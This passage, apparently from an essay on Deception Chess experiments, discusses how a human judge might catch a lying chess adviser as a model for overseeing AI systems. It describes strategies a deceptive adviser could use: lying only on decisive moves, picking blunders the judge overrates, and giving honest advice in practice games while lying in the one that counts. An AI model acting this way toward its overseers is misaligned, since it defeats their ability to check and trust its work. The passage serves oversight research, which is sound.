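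One reader of the Deception Chess posts proposed a useful first step that involved no lying. A player would receive recommendations from two engines without knowing which was stronger. In one version, the player would see only each engine's top move and its score. A second version would add the lines of play behind that move, and a third would let the player use both engines freely. A player who could tell which engine to trust would do nearly as well as one advised only by the stronger engine. The reader suspected that people might side with the weaker engine because its recommendations would match their own choices more often.

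He also estimated how little you can learn about a player's strength from one move. Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and a single game is enough to distinguish reasonably well between players 300 points apart, which gives about nine distinguishable levels. If a game consisted of 30 equally important and independent choices, one choice would be enough to distinguish only 9/√30 levels, or fewer than two. In real chess, most moves hardly affect the result and a few decide it, so a lying adviser can be honest about most moves and lie only about the decisive ones.

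### Catching a liar

Honest advisers also make mistakes, but a lying adviser can choose the bad move that a particular judge overrates most. In the earlier example, this made the judge do worse than a coin toss. Bad advice can be selected this way without anyone intending it. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that if developers select AI systems for research that looks promising to a reviewer, they also reward research that fools the reviewer. Another participant in the discussion thought it very unclear how big this problem would be.

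A judge can check an adviser's proposed line by playing it out, for example on a second chessboard, and trying other replies. This would have exposed the blunder in Max's game after one move, but six moves by each side were not enough to expose the one in Willis's second position. The check also depends on someone finding the opponent's best replies, which a lying adviser will not volunteer.

To play out a line, a player must be able to restore the position and know from the rules exactly what each move does. Leike's reviewers can do neither if running the suspicious program once could do the damage. Playing a line to the end also amounts to a test game, which the rules of Deception Chess were meant to exclude. Participants who discussed those rules saw that it is hard to separate discussion from play, because two advisers who keep answering each other's moves in conversation are already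 playing a game.

The player can cross-examine the advisers without a second attempt at the game, by asking each to attack the other's most important claim and following the argument until one runs out of answers. The liar will find it harder to keep a consistent story if neither adviser can hear the other's replies. But the player has to identify the important claim, and the refutation has to be short enough to follow. Questioning also takes time, which Max did not think he had.

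The player can also ignore the arguments and track the results of following an adviser over many games. This works only if the player can play again and a loss does little harm, because the player has to lose some games to learn anything. Even then, spot-checking a few moves is not enough. If one of an adviser's 40 recommendations is a planned blunder, checking ten at random will miss it 75% of the time. The final result is more likely to reveal the damage, but only if the adviser lies in the games that the player counts. An adviser who can tell which game matters can give good advice in all the practice games and lie in that one.
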